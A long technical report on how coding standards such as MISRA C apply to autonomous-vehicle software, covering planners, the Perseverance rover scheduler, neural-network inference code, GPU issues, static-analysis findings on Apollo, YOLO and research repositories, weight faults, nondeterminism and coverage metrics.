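Autonomous software often begins as research meant to show that an idea works. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) asked scientists who program about version control, testing, code review and continuous integration, which builds and tests software automatically after each change. Of roughly 870 respondents, 191 were unfamiliar with all four. Only 228 had heard of continuous integration, and 76 of those used it more than half the time. Most of these scientists do not write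 embedded software, so the survey does not measure what embedded teams do, but researchers may bring the same habits to embedded projects.

Research software can be developed with discipline. NASA's Copilot, which is unrelated to the AI assistants of that name, generates C code that monitors a running system. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) reports that Copilot's developers follow a process for Class D, NASA's category for research and technology software. They trace every change to a recorded issue and reproduce each bug with a script before accepting the fix. Code that Copilot generates has since supported missions in the more demanding Class C. Code from less careful research projects can also move into critical use, and the team that receives it then needs to check which rules its developers followed.

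Some programmers do not know that the standards exist. In *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (2021), 38.6 per cent of C and C++ developers knew of MISRA and 28.9 per cent knew of CERT's coding standard. 16.9 per cent knew Annex J of the C standard, which lists the language's undefined and unspecified behaviour. Developers who have never seen that list may not realise that C needs restricting.

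A team may have no obvious standard to follow because of the language it uses. In the 2019 survey, 35 people had deployed C, 29 had deployed C++ and 16 had deployed Python. MISRA has no guidelines for Python, and Python's best-known style guide, PEP 8, mainly covers layout and naming. A team could still write its own rules, such as requiring checks on the type and range of every value that Python code sends to the braking controller. Since most deployed software was in C or C++, language can explain only a minority of the projects without a standard.

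#### Weak enforcement

A standard has little effect if nobody checks that the code follows it. Electronic Specifier's *Engineers Believe In Coding Standards But Fail To Effectively Enforce Them* reports a survey of engineers across Europe by the toolmaker PRQA. About three-quarters of the engineers believed that coding standards produce better code, but only a third of companies used tools to enforce them. The rest relied on trust and manual checks. PRQA sold such tools, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Barr Group survey also found that many safety-critical projects used no static analysis.

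Enforcement can also be strict but pointless. Electronic Specifier Design's *This is not a lifebelt* (2013) criticises the way "100% MISRA C compliance" had become a box for auditors to tick. Programmers who know MISRA only as paperwork are unlikely to adopt it on a project that doesn't require it. They can also point to the mixed evidence on whether compliance reduces faults.

#### Obstacles to modelling

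A team that does not use models has no need for a modelling standard, so reasons to avoid modelling help explain the 48 per cent. Vogelsang and colleagues counted how many of their 20 interviews mentioned each obstacle to model-based systems engineering:

- Existing tools and habits came up in 15 interviews. Some employees preferred Excel, and some modelling tools could not exchange data with the company's other tools.
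- In 13, people doubted that the method suited their situation. One said it would take "a huge emergency" to justify the cost of a tool.
- Twelve mentioned uncertainty about whether the investment would pay off.
- Eleven mentioned employees' lack of the necessary skills.

The counts show how many interviewees held these opinions, but not whether the opinions were correct. In 2016, the researchers interviewed people chosen from their own contacts and project partners, all working in Germany. The researchers were trying to spread model-based engineering through their project, so they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

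The same interviewees expected considerable benefits, especially in managing complexity, but many could not explain which part of the method would produce them. This makes it hard to persuade a sceptical manager to pay for tools and training. Vogelsang and colleagues recommend specific goals and small steps, and many interviewees favoured a pilot project. For the braking function, a team could model only the controller, adopt a few MAB rules and count the mistakes simulation finds before anyone writes C.

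### Telling a sound internal standard from none

In the 2019 survey, nine or ten people answered "other" when asked for their coding standard. Some named a company's standard, such as that of Thales, and others named an internal one. An internal standard can be as strict as MISRA C, or it can be a page of indentation rules that developers no longer consult. The following questions help an assessor determine which kind a project has.

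| Question | Sound internal standard | No standard in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the rules? | In a dated document that names the language edition and the compiler | "We follow best practice" |
| Which rule prevents a read of an unset variable? | An engineer can find the rule and explain it | The rules cover only layout and naming |
| How does the team check each rule? | A list gives the tool setting or the reviewer responsible | The team trusts programmers to remember |
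| What did the checker report three months ago? | The team can produce the report and show what it did about it | The first report dates from the week before the audit |
| Who approves an exception? | Someone other than the programmer, with a written reason | The programmer switches off the warning |
| Which rules apply to libraries, generated code and scripts? | Each has its own rules and checks | "We didn't write that" |
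| How do engineers use their modelling language? | Written rules cover the meaning of the diagrams and the tool's settings | "We use UML" |

The answers about exceptions to the rules are often the most informative. A large embedded program nearly always needs a few exceptions, for instance to access hardware. A team with no record of any probably either does not check its rules or does not write down what it finds.

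Electronic Specifier Design describes the MISRA guidelines as building blocks that a team can use to write an internal coding standard for its own circumstances. The team should compare its rules with MISRA's and record why it left out any MISRA rule.

An assessor can also test the process by submitting a short file with known faults, such as the first version of `must_brake`. The team should run its normal checks with its everyday settings, then show which rule or review step catches each of the four faults.

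## Applying the coding rules to planners and neural-network code

Most autonomous components in the 2019 survey were programmed rather than learned, so ordinary coding rules apply to them. Planners are the hardest to fit to the rules because they search through possibilities, and how much they search depends on the situation. Code that runs a trained neural network is easier to fit because it does the same arithmetic on every image, but this advantage largely disappears when the code moves to a graphics processor.

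### Rule engines and state estimators

A rule engine applies a list of if-then rules to the current facts. Suppose the braking function has 20 rules, including "if the reading is invalid and the speed is above 30 km/h, warn the driver". If the engine tests each rule once per control cycle, its loop has 20 passes.

If one rule's conclusion can trigger another rule, the engine has to go through the list again, and two rules that undo each other's conclusions could keep it running forever. One remedy is to let rules add facts during a cycle but never remove them, and to stop after the first round that adds nothing. With 20 rules that can each add one fact, the engine needs at most 21 rounds, or 420 tests.

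A state estimator combines noisy measurements into a best guess. The best-known kind, the Kalman filter, gives a new measurement less weight the more uncertain it is. Suppose the filter predicts that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a variance of 4, and the detector reports 18 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter moves its estimate by 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 per cent, of the difference, to 18.4 metres. The number of quantities the filter tracks fixes the size of every array and loop, so it can easily follow the coding rules. The programmer mainly has to guard the division, which fails if both variances are zero.

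Coding rules that cover a reasoning engine do not necessarily cover the models it runs. *Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS* (Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues) describes NASA's Autonomy Operating System (AOS), a platform for uncrewed aircraft. AOS adds general reasoning engines to NASA's core flight software, and developers write models for the engines to run. Some of these models are in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and the engine searches for a combination of them that answers a question.

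One Prolog rule calculates a runway's heading as ten times its number, so runway 31 has a heading of 310 degrees. Another adds 180 degrees for the downwind leg, which aircraft fly parallel to the runway in the opposite direction, giving 130 degrees. If a developer typed 90 instead of 180, the aircraft would fly a heading of 40 degrees. A MISRA check of the C code around the model would give the same result with either number.

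Prolog also relies on recursion and backtracking (returning to an earlier choice and trying another). The AOS developers limit backtracking in places with Prolog's "cut" operator, which prevents the engine from going back. Cuts reduce the search but do not by themselves set a limit that a tool can prove. For a small set of rules, a team could run Prolog during development and put the answers in a C table. A table of headings for 36 runway numbers, five legs of a landing circuit and two sides to fly it on would have 360 two-byte entries and take up 720 bytes.

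### Searching for a plan

A planner has to compare sequences of actions. Suppose engineers extend the braking function so that every quarter of a second it chooses whether to brake hard, brake gently, hold its speed, steer left or steer right. Over the next two seconds it makes eight choices, which gives 5⁸, or 390,625, possible plans. The search tree contains 488,281 situations, counting the starting point and the intermediate steps.

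A recursive search would never go more than nine calls deep, so its stack would be safe, but MISRA and Holzmann both ban recursion. The programmer therefore needs a loop and a fixed-size array of situations still to examine.

The size of the array depends on the order of the search. Depth-first search follows one plan to its end before trying the next, and never has more than 33 situations waiting. At 16 bytes each, they take 528 bytes. Breadth-first search examines every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. It eventually holds all 390,625 final situations, which take 6.25 megabytes. Either version can avoid `malloc`, but only the depth-first one would fit in a typical small controller.

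The loop limit is a bigger problem. If each situation takes 200 clock cycles, a full search on an 80 MHz processor takes 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. The engineers might therefore stop the search after 20,000 situations, which take 50 milliseconds. A tool can easily prove that the loop never exceeds this limit, so the loop satisfies Holzmann's rule.

However, 97,656 of the situations belong to plans that start with the same action. A depth-first search that begins with "brake hard" would use up its 20,000 situations before it considered any other first action, so the car would never steer. If the engineers shorten the plans to six steps, the whole tree has 19,531 situations and fits within the limit. The planner then looks only 1.5 seconds ahead, and someone has to decide whether that is far enough.

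The coding rules require a planner's loops to have a limit, but they do not specify a safe action for a car whose plan is unfinished when the planner reaches that limit. A reviewer should therefore ask what the planner returns in that case, and ask for tests that force it to reach the limit.

### The planner on the Perseverance rover

NASA's Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner on Mars since October 2023. The rover can communicate with Earth only at certain times, and the operations team can't predict exactly how long each activity will take. If a drive finishes early, the planner can use the spare time and energy for another activity.

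*Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) describes the planner's early design. The rover's processor runs at 133 MHz and has 128 megabytes of working memory. According to JPL slides, the planner shares the processor with about 90 other tasks. Engineers wrote the flight software in C and divided it into modules that run as separate tasks and send each other messages, the arrangement JPL's coding standard recommends.

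The operations team sends the rover a file containing a few hundred possible activities, each with about ten resources and constraints. The planner then repeats the following cycle:

1. It reads the rover's current state, including the battery charge and the activities already completed.
2. It takes the activity with the highest priority and looks for start times that break no constraint.
3. It places the activity in the schedule and updates its predictions of energy, data volume and other resources. If no start time works, it discards the activity for this cycle.
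4. It does the same for the next activity, and continues down the list.
5. It sends off the activities that are due to start before the next cycle.

The planner never goes back to move an activity it has already placed. JPL (2025) gives computing time as the reason, and Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) list limited computing resources among the main challenges. The design also suits the coding rules, because it replaces an open-ended search with one pass through a list.

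The planner tests possible start times only at points where a predicted resource changes. For a rough count, suppose 300 activities each change a resource twice, once at the start and once at the end. For each resource, the planner then tests at most 598 points for the last activity and 89,700 for all 300 together. Wake-ups and heating, which the planner adds itself, would increase the total. By comparison, a planner that considered every possible selection of the 300 activities would have 2³⁰⁰ selections to check, a number with 91 digits.

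The disadvantage is that the planner can miss a better schedule. For example, a one-hour drilling activity might be able to start at any time between 10:00 and 13:00, while a photograph of a shadow is possible only at 10:00, and the two can't run together. If drilling has the higher priority and the planner places it at 10:00, the planner discards the photograph, even though drilling could have started at 11:00.

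The mission handles this partly through its operating procedures. The operations team marks some activities as mandatory and must ensure that the rover has enough resources for all of them under normal conditions. The planner may add an optional activity only if it does not prevent a mandatory one, and the rover aborts an optional activity that runs too long. An assessor would need to examine these procedures as well as the code.

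Rabideau and Benowitz's prototype stores its predictions in sets that grow and shrink as it plans. Software like this can follow the ban on allocating memory after start-up by reserving a pool of entries in advance. For 300 activities with ten entries each, at 32 bytes per entry, the pool needs 96,000 bytes, and the program must reject any file with more than 300 activities. The pool prevents the program from running out of memory unexpectedly, but a programmer can still forget to return an entry or use it after returning it. Analysis tools that detect these mistakes with `malloc` may miss them with a project's own pool.

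### Fault rates in NASA's Autonomy Operating System

*The Anatomy of Software Changes and Bugs in Autonomous Operating System* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2023) examined 772 bugs in the 26 components of AOS. It found that programmers changed the autonomous components significantly more than the others and fixed significantly more bugs in them per thousand lines of code. Most of the bugs were in a small number of components and files.

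The size of the autonomous components cannot explain the difference, because the researchers counted fixes per thousand lines. The autonomous components may have needed more fixes because much of their code was new, and new code usually needs more repairs. AOS, by contrast, is built on flight software that NASA had already developed for small spacecraft. The developers may also have tested the autonomous components harder and so found more of their bugs. The comparison gives a team good reason to spend more of its review time on autonomous components, but it does not prove that autonomy causes faults or that a coding standard would have prevented them.

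Other studies suggest that autonomous software has both ordinary faults and faults specific to its task. As Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues report, Wang and colleagues collected 569 bugs from two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, and classed 168 (30 per cent) as specific to uncrewed aircraft. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 bug fixes in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware and found that fixes to path planning were among the most common. A coding standard can help with an array overrun in a planner, but it is unlikely to reveal that the planner chose the wrong lane.

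### One network layer in C

A neural network consists of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The following function runs one layer of the pedestrian detector, with 64 inputs and 32 outputs. Each output comes from one artificial neuron, which here adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum of the inputs. The listing omits the weights and biases.

```c
#define N_IN   64U
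#define N_OUT  32U

bool dense_layer(const float32_t in[N_IN], float32_t out[N_OUT])
{
    static const float32_t weight[N_OUT][N_IN] = { /* 2,048 numbers */ };
    static const float32_t bias[N_OUT] = { /* 32 numbers */ };
    uint32_t i;
    uint32_t j;

    if (!c_assert(in != NULL))
    {
        return false;
    }
    if (!c_assert(out != NULL))
    {
        return false;
    }
    for (j = 0U; j < N_OUT; j++)
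    {
        float32_t sum = bias[j];

        for (i = 0U; i < N_IN; i++)
        {
            sum += weight[j][i] * in[i];
        }
        if (!c_assert(isfinite(sum) != 0))
        {
            return false;
        }
        out[j] = (sum > 0.0F) ? sum : 0.0F;
    }
    return true;
}
```

Both loops have constant limits, so a tool can prove that the function does exactly 32 × 64 = 2,048 multiply-adds if no check fails. At no more than 10 clock cycles each, they take at most 256 microseconds in total on an 80 MHz processor. Unlike the planner, the layer needs about the same time whether the road is empty or crowded.

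Memory use is equally predictable. The 2,048 weights and 32 biases are 32-bit floating-point numbers, so they take 2,080 × 4 = 8,320 bytes. They never change while the car is running, so the compiler can place them in read-only memory. The inputs take another 256 bytes and the outputs 128. The code uses no recursion and never calls `malloc`.

The types can comply too, since all the arithmetic uses one floating-point type. But C does not check the length of an array that a caller passes, so if a caller supplied only 48 inputs, the function would read past the end of the array. MISRA's Rule 17.5 covers this mistake, and a checker has to look at the calling code to find it.

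#### Invalid numbers

Floating-point arithmetic can produce infinities and NaN ("not a number"), which results, for example, from dividing zero by zero. Directive 4.15 of MISRA C requires the program to detect such results. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, cite a robotics system in which a NaN could cause uncontrolled acceleration.

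In the detector, a NaN could do the opposite and make it miss a pedestrian. The comparison `NaN > 0.0F` is always false, so without the `isfinite` check the last line of the loop would turn a NaN into an ordinary 0. Later layers would receive a valid number with no sign of the error.

The check also depends on the compiler's settings. Programmers often use GCC's `-ffast-math` option to speed up numerical code, but it lets the compiler assume that NaNs and infinities never occur. The compiler may then delete the check, much as compilers delete the overflow guard `if (x + 1 > x)`. The team should ban the option for this file and test the compiled function with a NaN as input.

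Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such errors are harder to assess in a network than in ordinary code. A reviewer can usually tell what an array in a conventional program is for, and so what a bad value in it would do, but the effect of a bad value in a network depends on how sensitive the network is to it. This is a reason to follow the rules on undefined behaviour strictly in inference code.

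#### Eight-bit integers

Many small processors run networks with eight-bit integers to save memory and time. The 2,048 weights then take 2,048 bytes instead of 8,192, but overflow becomes a risk. The product of two eight-bit signed numbers can be as large as 128 × 128 = 16,384, so the sum of two products can reach 32,768, one more than a 16-bit signed integer can hold. The sum of 64 products is at most 1,048,576, which fits in 32 bits.

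A programmer who stores the sum in 32 bits and converts the numbers before multiplying them can prove that the sum never overflows, provided the bias also has a limit. The proof holds for all possible weights, so the team does not have to repeat it after retraining.

### Generating C from a trained network

A detector may have dozens of layers and thousands of weights, too many to code by hand, but a generator can read the file that describes a trained network and write the C code. For each layer, it produces loops with constant limits, like those in `dense_layer`, and a table of weights. It can also calculate in advance how much memory the intermediate results need, and reuse an array once no later layer needs its contents.

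The alternative to generated code is an interpreter, a general program that loads the network file when the device starts and works through its layers. An interpreter makes it easy to replace the network. But its loop limits come from the file, so a tool can't prove them from the source code alone, and the program has to check the file's sizes and contents before using them. With generated code, all the sizes are available to the compiler and the analyser.

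If the generator is deterministic, a team can treat its output as automatically generated code and use MISRA's relaxed categories. Retraining a network without changing its structure should alter only the tables of numbers, which a reviewer can confirm by comparing the old and new files. The MISRA report should also stay the same, even if the new network is much worse at recognising pedestrians.

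Back-to-back testing of the original network and the generated C will usually show small differences, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while subtracting first gives 1. The team needs to set a tolerance before testing and closely check images where a small difference changes the output from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian".

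The last stage of a detector often needs handwritten code. The network may mark the same person several times, so the program compares the marks in pairs and removes duplicates. The number of marks varies from image to image, and so does the number of comparisons. A limit of 100 marks allows at most 4,950 comparisons, but the program then has to discard some marks in a very crowded scene, and it should preferably keep the nearest ones.

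### Why graphics processors are harder

The example layer is tiny compared with a typical first layer for images, which slides small filters over the whole picture. For a picture of 320 by 240 pixels in three colours and 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, such a layer needs 320 × 240 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 16, or about 33 million, multiply-adds. At 10 clock cycles each, these would take about four seconds on the 80 MHz processor, which is too slow for emergency braking even if the C code follows every rule.

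Developers therefore often use a graphics processor, which can do thousands of multiplications at once. They program NVIDIA's graphics processors in CUDA, which extends C++ to run one function on many threads simultaneously. A CUDA version of `dense_layer` could replace the outer loop with 32 threads, one for each output. Each thread would use its own number to select the output it calculates.

Replacing a loop with parallel threads removes a loop limit that a checker could have verified. Suppose a programmer starts 64 threads instead of 32 and forgets to make the extra ones stop. Threads 33 to 64 then write past the end of the output array. A checker would find no faulty loop in the function, and the number of threads may be in a different file.

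| Subject | C on an ordinary processor | CUDA on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Standard C | C++ with NVIDIA's extensions, which some checkers cannot read |
| Memory | Fixed arrays | Often allocated by library calls while the program runs |
| Errors | The function returns false | Starting a function on the graphics processor returns no result, so the program must check for errors separately |
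| Order of additions | The loop fixes it | It can vary if several threads add to the same total |
| Running time | Engineers can calculate a limit from the loops | It also depends on the driver, the hardware's scheduling and other work on the same processor |

Disciplined programmers can avoid some of these problems by allocating all memory at start-up, checking for errors after every step and computing each total in a single thread. But most projects call large libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN instead of writing their own network layers, and NVIDIA distributes cuDNN's core without source code. A team can check its calls to such a library, but not the code that does most of the arithmetic.

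Under MISRA's compliance process, the library is adopted code, and the team has to assess its safety by other means. It could ask the supplier for evidence, test the library with the exact layer sizes the detector uses, and fix the version so that an update cannot change the results without the team noticing. If the network is small enough, it is easier to generate plain C and avoid the graphics processor.

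### What checks of real code found

The worked layer shows that inference code can comply with the coding rules, but it doesn't show whether existing code does. Researchers have checked an open-source driving system, a widely used detector and a large collection of research code, though with different tools and rules.

#### Apollo

In 2019, Tabani and colleagues compared Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, with the software guidelines of ISO 26262. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) reports that Tabani's team found significant gaps, especially in modules that use deep-learning libraries on graphics processors. Those libraries were not designed for safety-critical use. This fits the difficulties with CUDA, but a comparison from 2019 is poor evidence about Apollo's current code.

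*Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the analyser CodeQL to check more recent releases of Apollo, up to version 9.0 from December 2023, as well as Autoware and the simulator AirSim. Integer overflow accounted for 59.6 per cent of the weaknesses and poor checking of inputs for 16.1 per cent. Most weaknesses were in modules related to perception, and they often remained in the code for more than six months.

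The researchers used CodeQL to find security weaknesses, not MISRA violations, and the shares depend on which checks they ran. But MISRA's arithmetic rules do address overflow. In these projects, many of the problems in the perception code were ordinary C++ problems, which a team could have started fixing without waiting for a machine-learning standard.

#### YOLO

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a popular family of neural networks that find objects in images. Bloomfield and colleagues used MathWorks' Polyspace Bug Finder to analyse a version written mainly in C, which their partners had used in an early prototype of a speed control for a golf buggy. The analysis included the program that classifies images, the training code, NVIDIA's code for the graphics processor and code for reading a webcam.

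They found several kinds of problem:

- The program sometimes failed to close files or release memory, which could eventually make it crash.
- Many calls to `free`, which releases memory, had no check that the call was valid. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this could load wrong but plausible weights into the network.
- The training code could divide by zero.
- Two parts of the program could use the same image at once during live display. If the classifier received a partly overwritten image, it could miss an object or detect one that was not there.

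The code also violated two mandatory MISRA rules, 21.17 and 21.18, on the standard functions for handling strings and blocks of memory. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a corrupted configuration file could trigger undefined behaviour through the violations of Rule 21.17. Rule 21.18 requires correct sizes in calls to these functions. They link it to memory leaks, but a wrong size more directly risks reading or writing beyond the end of a buffer.

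They do not report how many violations they found, and they checked only the mandatory guidelines, a small part of MISRA C. The results are still useful because they identify which parts of the code are dangerous. Several of the problems arise when YOLO loads files or manages memory, and generated code with fixed tables of weights does neither. A team that has to use YOLO unmodified should at least detect when it has stopped working and put the vehicle in a safe state, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend.

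#### Research code for perception

Many new object detectors begin as Python programs that researchers publish with a paper. Camara and colleagues looked at models from KITTI and nuScenes, two public rankings of software that locates objects around a car. Of the 719 entries, 421 had no link to code. Camara and colleagues removed duplicates, variants and empty projects from the rest, which left 178 repositories to check.

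A repository counted as production-ready if it had no high-severity security problem and no critical error, meaning one that would stop the program from running or crash it. Only 13 of the 178 repositories (7.3 per cent) passed. About 90 per cent had at least one critical error, and 52 per cent had a high-severity security problem.

The error count may overstate the number of real errors. Camara and colleagues used the checker Pylint and acknowledge that it raises false alarms. Pylint reports an import error, which they class as critical, when it can't find a library, but the library may only have been missing from the computer that ran the check. The published figures are also inconsistent. An average of 55.7 errors per repository would give about 9,900 errors, but the paper gives a total of 1,612.

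The test is also too lenient about ignored errors. In 69 repositories, the code caught an error and did nothing about it. Camara and colleagues point out that a perception system could then miss a failed sensor reading and continue as normal. Ignoring an error this way is the Python equivalent of `(void)read_gap(&gap_m)`, the quick fix that makes the car brake for a missing reading. The security checker classes it as low severity, so a repository could be full of such code and still count as production-ready.

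The most common security problem, found in 144 repositories, was unsafe loading of trained weights. The Python file format can contain instructions as well as numbers, so a malicious file could run code as soon as someone loads it. A developer who downloads a detector should use the restricted loading option, which accepts only data. Repositories with more stars on GitHub did not have fewer errors.

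None of these tools checks MISRA rules, and the repositories are research projects, not products, so the 7.3 per cent does not measure how much perception software in cars complies with a coding standard. A car maker may take only the trained weights from such a project and generate new inference code for them. If it reuses the Python code instead, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering a rewrite in a language that tools can verify, because Python variables can change type at run time, which makes thorough static analysis difficult.

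## Finding what the rules leave out of a learned function

The function `dense_layer` can satisfy the coding rules whatever ordinary numbers its weight table contains. Training sets those numbers, and they determine whether the detector recognises a pedestrian. Changing one of them can leave the MISRA report unchanged, so the report gives little information about them.

### Changing the sign of one weight

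Suppose `weight[5][12]` should be 0.8 but is −0.8. A bug in the program that writes the C file could cause this, or training could have produced the wrong number. With a pedestrian ahead, input 12 is 2.0, and the bias and the other 63 products add up to −0.5.

| | Weight 0.8 | Weight −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of input 12 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Sum | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| Output, after replacing a negative sum with 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

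The neuron no longer responds to the pedestrian. Whether the detector now misses the pedestrian depends on how much this neuron affects the later layers. If input 12 is 0 on an empty road and the other terms still add up to −0.5, the output is 0 with either weight, so tests without pedestrians would not reveal the change.

The results of the coding checks stay the same:

| Kind of rule | What a checker or reviewer examines | Result with −0.8 |
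|---|---|---|
| Types | All the arithmetic uses 32-bit floating point | Passes: −0.8 has the same type as 0.8 |
| Control flow | Both loops have constant limits | Passes: still 2,048 multiply-adds |
| Memory | Fixed arrays, no `malloc`, no access past the end | Passes: the constants still take 8,320 bytes |
| Return values | The function reports errors and the caller tests for them | Passes: −2.1 is a valid number, so the function returns true |
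| Naming | Names are distinct and follow the convention | Passes: the table is still called `weight` |
| Complexity | Cyclomatic complexity of 15 or less | Passes: still 7 |

Some rules depend on a number's value, such as those against dividing by 0 or indexing past the end of an array. But `dense_layer` only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so any weight that keeps the sum finite complies with the rules.

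Other checks can catch the change if it happens after training. Back-to-back testing can expose an error in the generated C file, and a checksum over the weight table can detect corrupted memory. If training produced −0.8, neither check detects it, because the C code agrees with the original network and the checksum is correct. Salay and colleagues similarly class a connection that changes by itself in a running network as an ordinary software fault, but treat faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's structure as specific to machine learning.

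#### How much one weight matters

Most changes to a single weight in a neural network have little effect. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, changed the signs of random weights in 48 image classifiers. For many of the classifiers, even 100,000 changes did not consistently reduce accuracy. But changing the sign of one carefully chosen weight in Mask R-CNN, a widely used object detector, lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

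Memory errors can still sharply reduce a network's accuracy after its weights are compressed to small integers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one random bit error in the compressed weights of an image classifier typically did not reduce accuracy, but an error in one of the few values stored at higher precision typically reduced it by 75 percentage points. A team's memory checks should therefore cover those values as well as the weight table.

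Average scores can also hide large losses in individual images. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) simulated single-bit faults in a detector tested on the KITTI street scenes. Faults in the values that neurons pass on changed the average scores by less than 0.1 per cent, but in 0.7 per cent of images the detector lost more than 30 per cent of its correct detections.

### Four things called nondeterminism

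Engineers often say that neural networks are nondeterministic, but they may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Where it arises | What a coding rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives a different network each time | The training program | Require fixed random seeds, which makes training easier to repeat |
| Additions happen in a varying order | Inference code on parallel hardware | Fix the order |
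| The program chooses at random on purpose | Language models, some planners | Ban random numbers or require a recorded seed |
| Nobody can predict the output for a new image | The trained parameters | Nothing |

A training program usually starts from random weights and shows the network its examples in random order. Fixing the seed, the number from which the program generates its random numbers, repeats these choices. It may still not reproduce the same network, because the results of parallel additions can vary. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to such variation. Even when training is repeatable, the network it reproduces can be a bad one. Once the team has chosen a network and stored its weights as constants, variation in training no longer affects the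 car.

The sum of floating-point numbers depends on the order in which the computer adds them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ add up to 0.1 if the computer adds the two large numbers first, but to 0 if it adds 0.1 and 10²⁰ first.

On a graphics processor, many threads may add to the same total using an "atomic add", which includes every contribution but does not fix the order, so the result can depend on which thread finishes first. Such variation is less common than many engineers assume. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. In the experiments for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), atomic adds in a few routines were the only source of variation between identical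 runs.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that two designs of graphics processor may use different routines for the same multiplication. A detector could therefore still give slightly different results on the development computer and in the car.

The software library can also affect a model's output. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards. Switching the library that did the arithmetic on one board changed the floating-point output for all 1,000 test images, but none of the predicted labels. An eight-bit version gave identical outputs on every board and with both libraries, because integer addition gives the same total in any order if nothing overflows. The order can still matter on some x86 chips,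 which use an instruction that limits intermediate sums to 16 bits.

Coding rules can deal with most of this. A project can ban atomic adds on floating-point numbers, fix the library version, and forbid compiler options such as `-ffast-math` that let the compiler reorder additions. The single-threaded loop in `dense_layer` already adds in a fixed order.

Some components make random choices by design. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some planners generate candidate paths at random in a similar way. MISRA C's Rule 21.24 bans the standard library's random-number functions, so such a planner would need another generator. Recording the seed would let engineers replay a failure. The pedestrian detector makes no random choices.

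With its weights frozen and its additions in a fixed order, the detector is deterministic. If it misses the man in the dark coat once, it will miss him in that image every time. Its behaviour on new images is still unpredictable, because nobody can tell from the code alone whether it will recognise the next man in a dark coat. No coding rule addresses this, and repeating old tests doesn't help because the results will be the same.

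A supplier may say that its detector cannot meet a requirement because AI is nondeterministic. The assessor should ask which of the four the supplier means, since a project can largely control the first three.

### Readable code around unreadable parameters

A reviewer can read `dense_layer` in a few minutes and confirm that it multiplies each input by the right entry in the table. But if one version of the table has 0.8 where another has −0.8, the reviewer can't tell from the code which is correct. In `must_brake`, a reader can see from the name `decel` and its comment that the number is a deceleration in cm/s², whereas the name `weight[5][12]` gives only a position in the table.

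Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a written specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. But the reviewer would need to be able to read the classifier's logic.

Researchers have developed partial substitutes, such as heat maps that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heat map might show that a detector passed a test by responding to the zebra crossing instead of the person on it. Salay and Czarnecki propose that teams check the reason for each test result this way. They accept an explanation as safety evidence only if it describes what the network actually did. Some explanation tools instead learn to produce justifications like a person's, which may sound convincing but have little to do with the network's calculation.

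#### Structural coverage

In ordinary code, a line that no test has executed may contain untested behaviour, but a neural network has no separate line for recognising someone in a wheelchair. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, note that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that the network's behaviour depends on the neurons' values.

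Researchers have therefore proposed measures specific to networks. The simplest, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that give an output above 0 in at least one test. High coverage is easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 per cent, and reports faulty behaviour that full neuron coverage had not revealed.

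*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out stricter criteria based on MC/DC. The tests must show that each neuron in one layer can independently change each neuron in the next. The criteria have four versions because, for either neuron, a change can mean switching on or off or changing in value by a certain amount. Usman and colleagues measured all four, using groups of neurons to keep the calculation manageable. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 recognise handwritten digits, and ResNet20 recognises objects in small photographs.

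| Network | Correct answers in the tests | Neuron coverage | MC/DC coverage, lowest to highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 91% | 100% | 6% to 100% |
| LeNet-5 | 93% | 96% | 8% to 15% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 100% | 25% to 100% |

ResNet20 reached full neuron coverage but still misclassified almost a third of the test images. The figures for LeNet-1 also show that "100 per cent MC/DC" means little for a network unless the supplier specifies which version of MC/DC it used.

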